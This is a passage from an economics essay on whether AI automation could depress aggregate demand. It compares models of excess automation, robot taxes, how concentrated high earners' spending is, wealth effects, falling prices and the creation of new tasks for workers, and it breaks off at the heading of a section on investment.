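| Workers receive nearly all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to cooperate | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining helps displaced workers earn more, so each layoff reduces spending by less. Retraining would close the gap completely if workers recovered their whole wage. If they moved to better-paid jobs, *ℓ* would become negative and firms would automate too little, because other firms would receive most of the new spending. But in the past, displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

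A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not they have lost a job, so it raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount and leaves the payoff from automating one more task unchanged. Payments only to displaced workers would change that payoff by raising *η*. A tax on profits also doesn't change how much a firm automates, because a firm that keeps 80 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

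Giving workers a share of profits does affect the choice, because they spend some of the money on the industry's products. But they spend only half of their share this way, and most of that half goes to a firm's rivals. A firm that gave up a dollar would get back about seven cents in sales, so firms would not share profits voluntarily.

Bargaining among firms fails because each firm gains by breaking any agreement to limit automation. Firms can't easily observe how much their rivals have automated, and retaliating later can't readily undo a rival's investment. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers leaves out the rivals that lose sales when the firm automates.

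Only the per-task tax charges a firm for exactly the part of the lost sales it doesn't already bear. The firm bears 0.05 of the 0.35 in lost sales, so a tax of 0.30 brings its total to 0.35. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. If the government returned the revenue to the firms as a lump sum, each would earn the cooperative profit. If it kept the money, each would earn 0.06 less than in the trap, so firms would have good reason to oppose the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers and retraining, which would shrink the externality and allow the tax to fall over time. They also warn that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad.

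Even within the model, mandatory severance would also reduce automation, so the claim that only a tax works is too strong. If a law required firms to pay 0.30 for each displaced worker, automation would fall to about 37 percent, because severance, like a tax, adds a cost to each automated task.

The ranking also measures only how much each policy reduces automation, so it doesn't show which policies would prevent a demand shortfall. At the private rate, total sales are 0.735 lower than at the cooperative rate. A basic income that added 0.735 to spending in the industry would restore those sales, but it scores zero in the ranking because firms would still automate 65 percent of their tasks.

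Some governments have moved toward such taxes. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, list South Korea's cut to its tax credit for automation, Nevada's excise tax on transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and a proposed tax in Geneva on shops that install automated checkouts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the South Korean policy, often called the first robot tax, may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think governments could use payroll records, purchasing records and audits to estimate roughly how much a firm had automated. But a tax on AI would be harder to run than a tax on automated checkouts, because one software subscription may replace some employees and help others, whereas a checkout visibly replaces a cashier.

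### Where the money goes

In this model, the seven firms produce the same quantity of goods at every automation rate, and only the price changes, from 1.81 at the cooperative rate to 1.70 at the private rate. Workers may be idle, but the firms always sell everything they make. The model therefore explains why firms might automate too much, but production doesn't fall as it does in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

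Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the losses of workers and owners but not the gains from lower prices to outside buyers, who provide about four-fifths of the industry's revenue in their example. The cooperative rate is the one a cartel would choose, and customers pay 6 percent more under it.

Counting those customers' savings still doesn't justify the extra automation. When automation rises from the cooperative rate to the private rate, buyers save 0.74 on the same goods, owners lose 0.32 and workers lose 1.47, for a net loss of 1.05. This assumes that displaced workers' replacement income comes from new jobs and that their idle time is worth nothing. AI then costs 0.30 per task and frees a worker who produces 0.30 elsewhere, so society gains nothing to offset the cost of integration. The best automation rate would be zero, and even a monopolist would automate too much. The loss comes mainly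 from displaced workers failing to find comparable work, and much less from competition among firms.

The claim that better AI makes the trap worse also has the problem of counting money instead of goods. When AI produces more per task than a person, each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating faster. Because they all do this, their market shares stay the same and the private rate rises. The cooperative rate doesn't rise, because total spending depends on workers' incomes, not on output. If output doubled, the price would halve, so the additional goods would add nothing to joint profit, even though people would have twice as many goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates these gains and that the result doesn't show better AI makes people worse off overall.

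*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, by Erhan Bayraktar of the University of Michigan, uses a model that measures consumption in goods and lets prices adjust. In the model, automation lowers long-run consumption if it heavily displaces less-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to move up, wears out old capital faster and enriches a small group of owners. Consumption rises with larger productivity gains, less displacement and wider ownership. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two cases.

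Money that leaves one industry may also reach another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-industry view understates the problem, because displaced workers cut their spending everywhere. Their formulas partly support this. If workers spent all their income at the firms in question instead of half, *ℓ* would double to 0.70. That would cancel the whole saving from automation, so the cooperative rate would be zero.

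But an economy-wide count would also have to include everyone else's spending. In the baseline model, owners' profits, AI fees and integration spending leave the industry and never return.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax one of these assumptions by letting owners spend part of their profits in the industry. If owners spend half, the same fraction as workers, the private rate falls only from 65 to 61 percent and the cooperative rate stays at 35. The remaining gap exists because nobody in the model spends the money that firms pay for integration. If the engineers and consultants who received it also spent half in the industry, layoffs would no longer reduce total sales, and the private and cooperative rates would both be 70 percent. Spending from the AI suppliers' income would raise sales further. The externality, like the slump in the previous section, therefore depends on whether the people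 who receive the money spend less of it than the workers who lost it would have.

The model also has no central bank. If lower interest rates revived some spending, one firm's layoffs would do less harm to the others.

### Falling wages and new firms

If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall, and replacing people saves firms less. In one example, the wage drops by 0.05 for every ten percentage points of automation. Firms then automate about 44 percent of their tasks, compared with about 26 percent if they cooperated. Lower wages reduce the excess automation but don't eliminate it, because each firm still bears only a seventh of the sales losses it causes.

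The 26 percent rate is for cooperating firms that ignore their effect on wages. Firms that coordinated fully would also account for the lower pay that more automation brings to the workers they keep. Including that effect raises their best rate to about 36 percent and reduces the gap from 18 percentage points to 8. Owners would then have less reason to hold back, and the additional profit would come from lower wages for their workers.

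Free entry doesn't solve the problem either. Lower profits keep some firms out, but those that enter still ignore most of the sales they take from one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find a case in which the threat of automation protects jobs. One more competitor would make automation worthwhile for every firm and cut everyone's profit, so that competitor stays out. The existing firms keep their workers and earn more than they would in a fully competitive market.

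### If a firm's best choice depends on its rivals

The dominant strategy comes from the assumption that AI saves a firm the same amount whether its sales are strong or weak. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) drop this assumption for local service firms such as law offices and design studios. Each firm in their model either keeps a team of specialists who work with AI or replaces part of the team with AI billed by use. Keeping the full team leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales, but the firm must pay the team's salaries even when sales are weak.

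Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI and has a payroll of 40. An automated firm keeps 60 cents and has a payroll of 20. Keeping the full team is more profitable if sales exceed 100. If all the firms keep their teams, local salaries might support sales of 110 per firm, and each would earn 48. If all of them automate, sales might fall to 90 per firm, and each would earn 34. If just one firm then rebuilt its team, it would earn 32.

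Both outcomes are stable, and every firm prefers the first. Firms' expectations can decide which one they reach. If they expect customers to return, they rebuild their teams and the customers do return, but if they expect sales to shrink, they automate and sales shrink. In this model, foresight can therefore either stop the layoffs or speed them up.

This changes the policy advice. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax has to stay in place for as long as displaced workers remain worse off. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams. The payment would cost the government nothing and end once the teams are back. They compare it to rules in California and China that make carmakers with too few electric vehicles buy credits from those with more. Firms may still need a reason to expect recovery, and if few teams are left, rebuilding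 them can cost more than it is worth.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, local ownership narrows the gap because local owners spend some of their profits nearby. But in Banerjee and Wang's model, it can make the bad outcome possible under a wider range of conditions, because fees for AI leave the region whoever owns the firms.

The model describes a city or region that buys AI from outside and shares an interest rate with the rest of the country, so a central bank would not cut rates to help it alone. Both features make lost spending harder to replace. They fit a town that depends on office work better than they fit the United States, where many of the AI suppliers and their shareholders are based.

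### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even if layoffs don't reduce other firms' sales. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers whose occupation is automated lose income at first, then recover part of it as they retrain and change jobs. In the meantime, they can't borrow as much as they would like. Firms decide how much to invest in automation based on the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can borrow or save freely. Displaced workers value a dollar now much more than that rate implies.

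Automation reduces income right away, but its benefits arrive slowly because they depend on workers moving to new occupations. Firms therefore automate too fast, even if there is only one. By contrast, a single firm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would have no externality to ignore.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to American data, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. Without a tax, half of the automation happens within 16 years. Under the best policy, it takes 22. That policy taxes automation investment at about 5 percent at first, rising to 7 percent over a decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), estimated it at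 about 4 percent, so the size of the gain from slowing automation is less certain than the case for doing it.

Paying displaced workers directly works better here than in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Payments large enough to replace the missing loans would remove the reason for the tax. Giving displaced workers the same benefit as the tax would cost about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for its existing program for workers displaced by trade.

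The mechanism may be weaker for AI than it was for industrial robots. Beraja and Zorzi note that language-based AI tends to affect skilled, higher-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or factory workers. That advantage lasts only while lenders expect these workers to find well-paid work again.

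## Whose spending is at risk?

Well-paid workers do a large part of the country's spending, but they can borrow and draw on savings when their pay stops, so displacing them might do little harm to demand. In his stress test of rapid AI adoption, Chen gives more weight to their spending. He argues that income losses at the top would cut American consumption far more than one would expect from the number of jobs lost. His argument depends on how much high earners spend, which is hard to measure.

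### How much the top fifth spends

The newest official figures, for 2025, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from its averages.

| Fifth of households, by income | Average pre-tax income | Average spending | Share of all spending | Spending relative to pre-tax income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $18,125 | $37,935 | 9% | 209% |
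| Second | $46,080 | $51,405 | 13% | 112% |
| Third | $78,584 | $68,983 | 17% | 88% |
| Fourth | $126,349 | $92,250 | 22% | 73% |
| Highest | $286,188 | $159,512 | 39% | 56% |

The top fifth starts at $160,635, so a couple earning $81,000 each belongs to it.

The research firm Moody's Analytics puts the top fifth's share much higher, at 60 percent in early 2026 (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Chen uses 59 percent, within a range of 47 to 65. He attributes the low end to the government's household survey, but that survey's figure is 39 percent.

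The Bureau asks households what they spent, but people forget some of what they buy. The richest are the most reluctant to answer, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The survey also leaves out spending on a household's behalf, such as employer-paid health insurance. Its total is now less than 60 percent of consumption in the national accounts (Horwich 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*). The survey seems to miss income at the top as well. The top fifth receives about 47 percent of income in this survey but 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that covers affluent households better, according to Hoham and Yang's *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*.

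Moody's calculates each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its estimated disposable income, not by asking people what they spend. Any error in either estimate therefore becomes an error in spending. Its figure for the top tenth's share of spending fell from 49 percent to 46 percent after it allowed for the higher taxes that rich people pay. Even that looks too high to Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley. He notes that most estimates give the top tenth between 30 and 37 percent of after-tax income, and its share of spending should be lower still because it saves more than other groups. Hoham and Yang, of the Dallas Fed, used the tax-adjusted method and estimated the top fifth's share of spending at 57 percent since 2020, up from 53 percent in the 1990s.

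The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* is an attempt to reconcile the two approaches. It scales the survey up to match the national accounts and raises spending in the top 5 percent to allow for underreporting. Even so, according to Horwich, the top tenth accounted for only about 26 percent of spending in 2023, the same as in 2000. But the Bureau allocates most of the missing spending in proportion to what households reported, which understates spending by the rich if they leave out a larger share of their spending than others do.

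The sources also disagree about recent growth. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, calculates that the top fifth's spending grew 4 percent after inflation in the year to March 2026, while everyone else's stayed flat. The New York Fed (2026) finds that among households earning over $125,000, retail spending has grown faster in each higher income bracket since 2023, except the highest one.

The top fifth's true share probably lies somewhere between 39 and 60 percent, which puts Chen's 59 close to the upper end.

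### Which workers are most exposed

*Exposure* usually means the share of a job's tasks that AI could greatly speed up. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. A task scores 1 if a current AI system could halve the time needed without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require additional software or image recognition, and 0 otherwise. Each occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by working time.

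The best-paid fifth of workers scores between 0.42 and 0.49, and the lowest-paid fifth between 0.09 and 0.13. The lower figures come from a version of the index that gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match what people already do with Claude, Anthropic's AI. In that version, 38 percent of the best-paid fifth work in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 0.5 percent of the lowest-paid fifth. Calibrating to Claude's users tilts the index toward well-paid office jobs, but the tilt exists without it. Even in the widely used 2023 index by Eloundou and colleagues, the top fifth scores 2.8 times as high as the bottom fifth.

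Anthropic reached a similar result in March 2026 by counting only tasks for which people already use Claude at work. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure.

We can't tell from exposure who will lose income. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may become more valuable or may make a colleague redundant. Equitable Growth, a research center, finds that people use Claude as an assistant mostly in better-paid occupations, and that occupations in which Claude does the task for them tend to pay less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the asset manager Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds that real wage growth in the highly exposed ones fell by 6.7 percent after 2023. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners. Chen's argument depends on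 high earners losing income too. AI's abilities suggest that they will, but this early evidence on pay points to losses among the lowest earners.

### Chen's concentration formula

Chen sorts households into fifths by income. In his formula, each fifth reduces total consumption by its share of spending times the fraction of its income that it loses. If *χ* is the top fifth's share of spending, *δ* is its loss, and nobody else gains, then

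fall in consumption ≥ *χ* × *δ*.

The inequality gives a minimum because the other four fifths may lose income too. With *χ* at 0.59, a 10 percent loss for the top fifth lowers total consumption by 0.59 × 0.10, or 5.9 percent. Chen estimates that consumption fell 5.0 percent in the 2007–2009 recession. Consumption makes up 68 percent of GDP in his calibration, so a 5.9 percent drop would equal about 4 percent of GDP before any further rounds of lost spending.

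| Source of the top fifth's share | Share of spending | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | 39% | 3.9% |
| Low end of Chen's range | 47% | 4.7% |
| Hoham and Yang, 2020 to mid-2025 | 57% | 5.7% |
| Chen's central estimate | 59% | 5.9% |
| Moody's, early 2026 | 60% | 6.0% |
| High end of Chen's range | 65% | 6.5% |

Elsewhere Chen gives a smaller figure for what he also describes as a 10 percent income shock. There the top fifth contributes 3.54 percentage points to a total fall of 3.92. The difference comes from a third factor, an exposure of 0.60:

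0.59 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0354.

In the first calculation, the top fifth loses 10 percent of its whole income. In the second, it loses 10 percent of only the income that is exposed to AI, which is 60 percent of the total, so its whole income falls by 6 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they describe shocks of different sizes.

Exposure is more concentrated at the top in Chen's figures than in the newer measurements. In his calculation, the bottom four fifths of households do 41 percent of the spending but contribute only 0.38 points, which implies an average exposure of about 0.09. Mouchel and colleagues find scores that low only in the lowest-paid fifth of workers. With their scores, the top fifth would contribute 2.5 to 2.9 points instead of 3.54, and the rest of the population would contribute more. The comparison is rough because they rank workers by pay and Chen ranks households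 by income.

Chen calls this concentration of spending an "amplifier". A given percentage loss of income does reduce total consumption more when it hits a household in the top fifth, but each dollar lost there reduces consumption less than a dollar lost elsewhere. In Hoham and Yang's figures, the top fifth accounts for 57 percent of consumption because it receives 60 percent of earnings. Under Chen's formula, a 10 percent loss of earnings in the top fifth removes 6 percent of all earnings and 5.7 percent of consumption. Taking the same amount of money from everyone else would remove about 6.5 percent of consumption.

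### Do high earners cut spending in proportion?

The slump argument is strongest if displaced workers spend nearly everything they earn, as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Chen assumes that people spend 85 cents of an extra dollar of labor income and 15 cents of an extra dollar of capital income, so moving a dollar from pay to profit lowers spending by 70 cents. He acknowledges that estimates for capital income are higher, at 30 to 40 cents. If the figure is 35 cents, spending falls by 50 cents.

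But the workers he expects to lose income are high earners, who save more than average and own most of the shares. If they would have spent only 60 cents of the lost dollar, the drop in spending shrinks to 25 cents. The income and wealth that make the top fifth's total spending so large also make it less sensitive to a lost paycheck. Chen's formula leaves this out because it assumes that a household losing 10 percent of its income cuts its spending by 10 percent.

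For the average top-fifth household in the official survey, a 10 percent loss is $28,619 a year, and cutting spending by the same percentage would reduce it by $15,951. If 30 percent of the lost pay would have gone in tax, the household is $20,033 worse off after tax, and it cuts spending by about 80 cents for each dollar of that after-tax loss.

Whether it would cut that much depends largely on how long the loss lasts. In the standard theory, which goes back to Milton Friedman in the 1950s, people base their spending on the income they expect over many years. For example, a 45-year-old might plan to work for 20 more years and expect to live for 40. Losing $20,000 a year after tax for two years would cost this worker $40,000, ignoring interest. Spreading that over 40 years means spending $1,000 less each year, or 5 cents for each dollar of the yearly loss. If the loss lasts until retirement,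 it costs $400,000, and the worker spends $10,000 less each year, or 50 cents per dollar.

If the whole top fifth behaved this way, consumption would fall by about 0.4 percent after the temporary loss and 3.7 percent after the lasting one, compared with 5.9 percent under the proportional rule. The rule's estimate is therefore far too high for a short interruption and somewhat too high for a permanent loss. Chen has reason to assume that AI's effects would be permanent, but displaced workers may not know that at first, and those who expect to find similar work soon will draw on their savings.

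Other factors make the spending response larger. An average loss of 10 percent could mean that one household in ten loses its entire income, and few families can spread that loss over 40 years. People also save more when their future pay becomes riskier, an effect included in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. This applies to workers who still have their jobs, who would far outnumber displaced workers. High earners also have plenty of optional spending to cut. The economist McNab told Fortune (2025) that once high earners expect a recession, their caution can help cause one.

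Hoham and Yang tested whether concentrated spending makes the economy more fragile. They simulated American households with the incomes and assets of 2022, and compared them with households from 1998, when spending was less concentrated. In one scenario, unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent for a year. In another, incomes stopped growing for a year, and in a third, the return on assets fell from 4 percent to zero. The job and income shocks reduced consumption less in the 2022 economy, because rich households pay for more of their spending from their assets. The fall in asset returns reduced consumption more in the 2022 economy, but both differences were small.

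This is evidence against the idea that concentration by itself makes consumption more vulnerable to job losses. It doesn't fully test Chen's scenario, because these shocks were brief and did not target high earners. Unemployment benefits also offset some of the lost income in the simulation, but in reality they replace only a small part of a large salary.

### Who owns the shares that would gain

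If AI turns salaries into profits, the money goes to shareholders. According to Pringle, the top fifth by income holds almost 90 percent of company shares and mutual funds. The top fifth as a whole could therefore lose pay and gain profits at the same time, though the losses and gains would often go to different households. A young software engineer and a retired company founder may both be in the top fifth, but only the engineer depends on a salary.

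Few people own enough shares to make up for lost pay. Zandi puts the price of American shares at about 19 times yearly earnings. At that price, an extra $28,619 a year in profits, enough to replace the 10 percent loss above, would add about $544,000 to the value of the shares. A household with $500,000 in shares would need their value to more than double to gain that much.

Shareholders also spend little of what they gain. *Surging equities and the trickle-up economy* (2026), by the consulting firm RSM, estimates that they spend an extra 1 to 1.5 cents for each dollar of gains. Another RSM calculation uses about 0.8 cents, and the estimates cited earlier run up to 2.8. At 0.8 cents, a 21 percent rise in the S&P 500 that added $7 trillion to share values raised consumption by about $53 billion, or a quarter of a percent. Offsetting a 5.9 percent fall in consumption would take about 24 rallies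 of that size, or about six if people spent 2.8 cents per dollar.

A lasting rise in profits raises share values by many times the yearly gain, so even a cent of spending per dollar of added wealth can matter. Suppose firms save $1 a year in pay and investors expect the extra profit to continue. At 19 times earnings, share values rise by $19, and shareholders spend between 15 and 53 cents more each year. The table compares this with what the displaced worker stops spending, ignoring taxes.

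| Worker's cut in spending, per dollar of lost pay | Shareholders spend 15 cents more | Shareholders spend 53 cents more |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cents (Chen's average worker) | 70 cents lost | 32 cents lost |
| 50 cents (the 45-year-old above) | 35 cents lost | 3 cents gained |

The first-round loss of demand from a displaced professional with savings could therefore range from nothing to substantial. Someone who lives from paycheck to paycheck would cut spending more for each dollar of lost income. So if losses fall on low-paid workers, as Apollo's figures suggest, each lost dollar would reduce demand more, but less spending would be at risk, because the lowest fifth accounts for only 9 percent of all spending.

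Everything in the table depends on rising share prices. In CitriniResearch's scenario, share prices crash while professionals lose their jobs, so the top fifth loses both wealth and earnings. Hoham and Yang's simulations suggest that falling asset returns threaten this group's spending more than job losses do. Zandi, who thinks parts of the market border on "speculative", also worries about falling asset returns.

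### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

When American workers lose pay to AI, many of the shareholders who gain also live in the United States. In a country that imports its AI, some of the money goes abroad. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* represents this with a single number, the fraction of automation profits that domestic households own. The rest counts as a claim by people abroad on the country's output.

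Suppose a German firm cuts its payroll by $100, pays $40 to an American AI supplier and keeps $60 as profit. If workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners spend 35, the workers cut their spending by $85 and the firm's German owners add $21, so spending in total falls by $64. If the supplier were German and its owners spent at the same rate, spending would fall by $50. Some of the $40 comes back if foreigners buy more German exports, which a weaker currency would encourage, or if Germans own shares in the supplier.

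Rich importing countries probably have the most to lose. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that the white-collar share of a country's workforce accounts for 91 percent of the variation in national exposure to AI, and that exposure rises with national income. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of jobs in Latin America, but that only 2 to 5 percent face a serious risk of automation. The exposed workers there are mostly educated people with formal jobs. Street vendors, cleaners and others without formal jobs face less direct competition from AI, but many sell to those employees and would lose customers if office salaries fell.

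## What could restore demand without policy?

CitriniResearch wrote that its spiral of layoffs had no natural brake, but economists replied within days that it has several that don't require government action. When AI makes things cheaper to produce, prices can fall so that wages buy more. People may buy more of the cheaper services, new kinds of work may appear, and profits may pay for investment. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University was confident enough in these forces to answer the title question of Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) with "No." Noah Smith was a little more cautious in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He saw two "vaguely plausible" ways for AI to crash the economy but thought neither likely, and he complained that the memo had no explicit macroeconomic model to check.

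### Falling prices

The economist Albrecht (2026) argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that prices are the missing brake on the memo's slump. Barro (2026), in *Good Things Are Good*, illustrates this with two married nurses who keep their jobs in the slump. They pay less for insurance, travel and the commission on a house, and spend the savings on a renovation or more weeks of summer camp. Most workers in the memo's scenario also still have jobs, since unemployment is 10.2 percent.

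Lower prices support demand because they move the savings from automation to people who spend most of them. In the German example, a firm cut its payroll by $100, and if all the money went to domestic owners, total spending fell by $50. Suppose instead that the firm pays $20 for AI and competition makes it pass the other $80 to customers through lower prices. If customers spend 85 cents of each dollar, as workers do, they spend $68 of that elsewhere. The AI supplier's owners spend $7 of the $20, so total spending falls by $10 instead of $50.

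This works only if firms compete. In a simulation on the blog Continuations, thirty competing firms pass their savings on, and the poorest tenth of households do better than they would with only two firms. With two firms and no redistribution, the poorest tenth can buy less than before, even though output rises sharply. Barro thinks the memo implies strong competition, since its software companies go bankrupt because their customers find cheaper alternatives.

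Cowen adds that AI companies can't earn billions from a flood of new goods unless most people can afford them. That is a good reason to doubt that large amounts of goods would go unsold, but it doesn't rule out idle capacity.

He also expects falling prices to make savers richer, which economists call a Pigou effect. If prices drop by 20 percent, $20,000 in the bank buys what $25,000 used to. But a borrower still has to repay the same number of dollars.

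### A pay cut and a mortgage

If a household's pay falls 10 percent, its real income stays the same only if its usual purchases also cost 10 percent less. When a share *b* of its budget gets cheaper by a fraction *p*, this requires

*b* × *p* = 0.10.

The table gives the price cuts needed to offset this pay cut and a larger one, ignoring taxes and assuming the household spends everything it earns.

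| Share of the budget that gets cheaper | Price cut needed if pay falls 10% | Price cut needed if pay falls 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 50% | Impossible |
| 10% | 100% | Impossible |

If a fixed mortgage payment takes 25 percent of the old budget, the first row is the best case, in which everything else gets cheaper, including food and fuel. If AI lowers only the price of services that make up 30 percent of the budget, those services have to become a third cheaper.

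The mortgage also reduces what a household can buy when all other prices fall as much as pay. If both fall 10 percent, a household without debt can buy as much as before. The household with the mortgage has 65 left after its payment, but the other things it used to buy now cost 67.5, so it has to buy about 4 percent less. If both fall 30 percent, it has to buy 14 percent less.

Michael Bloch, an investor, wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026), an optimistic and equally fictional counterpart to the memo. In it, households' incomes fall 10 percent but their non-housing expenses fall 20 percent, which makes the mortgage easier to pay. With these changes, the household in the example above would have 5 to spare. But if all the savings came from the services that make up 30 percent of its budget, the prices of those services would have to halve.

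In Bloch's account, households save $4,000 to $7,000 a year because AI agents do their taxes, shop for their insurance and book their travel. A 10 percent pay cut costs the average household in the top fifth about $20,000 after tax, or three to five times those savings.

Lower prices help everybody, but the losses from layoffs fall on the people who lose their jobs. In CitriniResearch's scenario, a product manager loses 75 percent of her pay. If her mortgage took a quarter of her old pay, it would now take all that remains, and everything else would have to be free for her to live as before. Thousands of nurses who benefit from lower prices could still spend enough to replace what she no longer buys, so total demand might recover even as her lender takes a loss.

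### Will people buy more?

Cheaper services can also save jobs in occupations that adopt AI. If AI lets a paralegal do twice as much work and the price halves, the number of paralegal jobs holds steady only if clients buy twice as much legal work. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates two effects of adopting AI. Adoption can make a whole firm more productive, which affects its demand for all its workers, and it also changes which tasks each type of worker does.

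Bank tellers are the usual example of customers buying enough more of a service to offset the labor saved by automation. For AI, the best early example is programming. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) reported that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, although coding tools were already good. This is weak evidence, because part of the rise could be a rebound. Peter Williams of 22V Research, quoted in Cingari's *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (2026), said white-collar postings had only just stabilized after more than two years of weakness.

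Lighting shows how demand can stop growing. Imas notes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not want 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

That matters for lamp makers but much less for total spending. If the price of preparing a family's taxes drops from $1,000 to $500, the family has $500 to spend on something else, because it doesn't need twice as many tax returns. Total demand falls only if the people with money run out of things to buy.

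The economist Imas imagines an island where this happens. It has 100 workers and 10 owners, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may live better, because fish is cheap. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, although the machines could produce 10,000.

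Imas turns the parable into a model in which people buy a baseline amount whatever their income, plus a fraction of what they earn. The baseline starts at 38. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. There is no investment at first, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. Because people already have almost all they want, the baseline rises only to 40. The average falls to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

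Imas argues that the labor share would have to fall a long way before output shrank, depending on how much more people buy when prices fall. But in his own example, where they buy only a little more, output shrinks once the labor share drops below 57 percent. If people instead kept spending the same amount on baseline goods as prices fell 30 percent, the baseline would rise to about 54, and output would not shrink until the labor share dropped below 37 percent. How much more people buy when prices fall therefore matters as much here as the number of jobs lost.

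Imas doubts that this appetite has a limit. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning, cosmetic surgery or video games, and AI could add life extension or personal companions that the rich would pay for. Citadel Securities makes the same point by noting that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the workweek would fall to 15 hours by the early twenty-first century, but people wanted more goods rather than more leisure. But new goods have not stopped the rich from saving. The top 1 percent of Americans save about half of their income, according to the estimates cited earlier.

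### New work for people

Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, would replace lost pay directly. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated its strength in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the United States between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.5 percent a year, and new tasks increased it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, before modern chatbots, automation reduced it by about 0.7 percent a year and new tasks increased it by only about 0.35 percent.

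CitriniResearch responds to the historical record by arguing that AI also improves at the new jobs. Albrecht replies with comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines each do best by specializing in the work for which they give up the least other output. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person gives in an hour, AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. The person gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense for AI to code and for people to provide care, even though AI is better at both.

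Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but it protects their pay only while AI is scarce enough to be worth more in other uses. In this example, AI does ten hours' worth of a nurse's care in one hour, so a nurse can charge $30 an hour only if an hour of AI costs at least $300. If an hour of AI costs $1, nobody has reason to pay a human more than 10 cents an hour for the same care.

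Citadel Securities expects computing power to remain scarce, so firms that tried to replace many workers at once would bid up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. How soon that would happen depends on how much cheaper machines are to begin with. In the memo, a $200-a-month agent does the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary. CitriniResearch invented those figures, but Shah has made a similar claim about real costs. In The Brainstorm's *AI Debate With Citrini Report Co-Author* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, he said machine intelligence costs a hundredth or a thousandth as much as human intelligence.

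Some work may remain because customers want a person to do it. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with Imas and Phil Trammell, calls this the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human taking part. CitriniResearch thinks people overestimate how common such work is. In its memo, home buyers stop using estate agents once software can provide the same market knowledge, since many such relationships were "simply friction with a friendly face". These views could both be right about different jobs, since people may want a human priest or violinist but not a human insurance broker.

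Rising wages would not prove that reinstatement will continue. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia argues that automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse suddenly. As long as people still do some essential tasks, better machines make those tasks more valuable. That advantage disappears once machines can do those tasks too.

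### Investment and the AI economy

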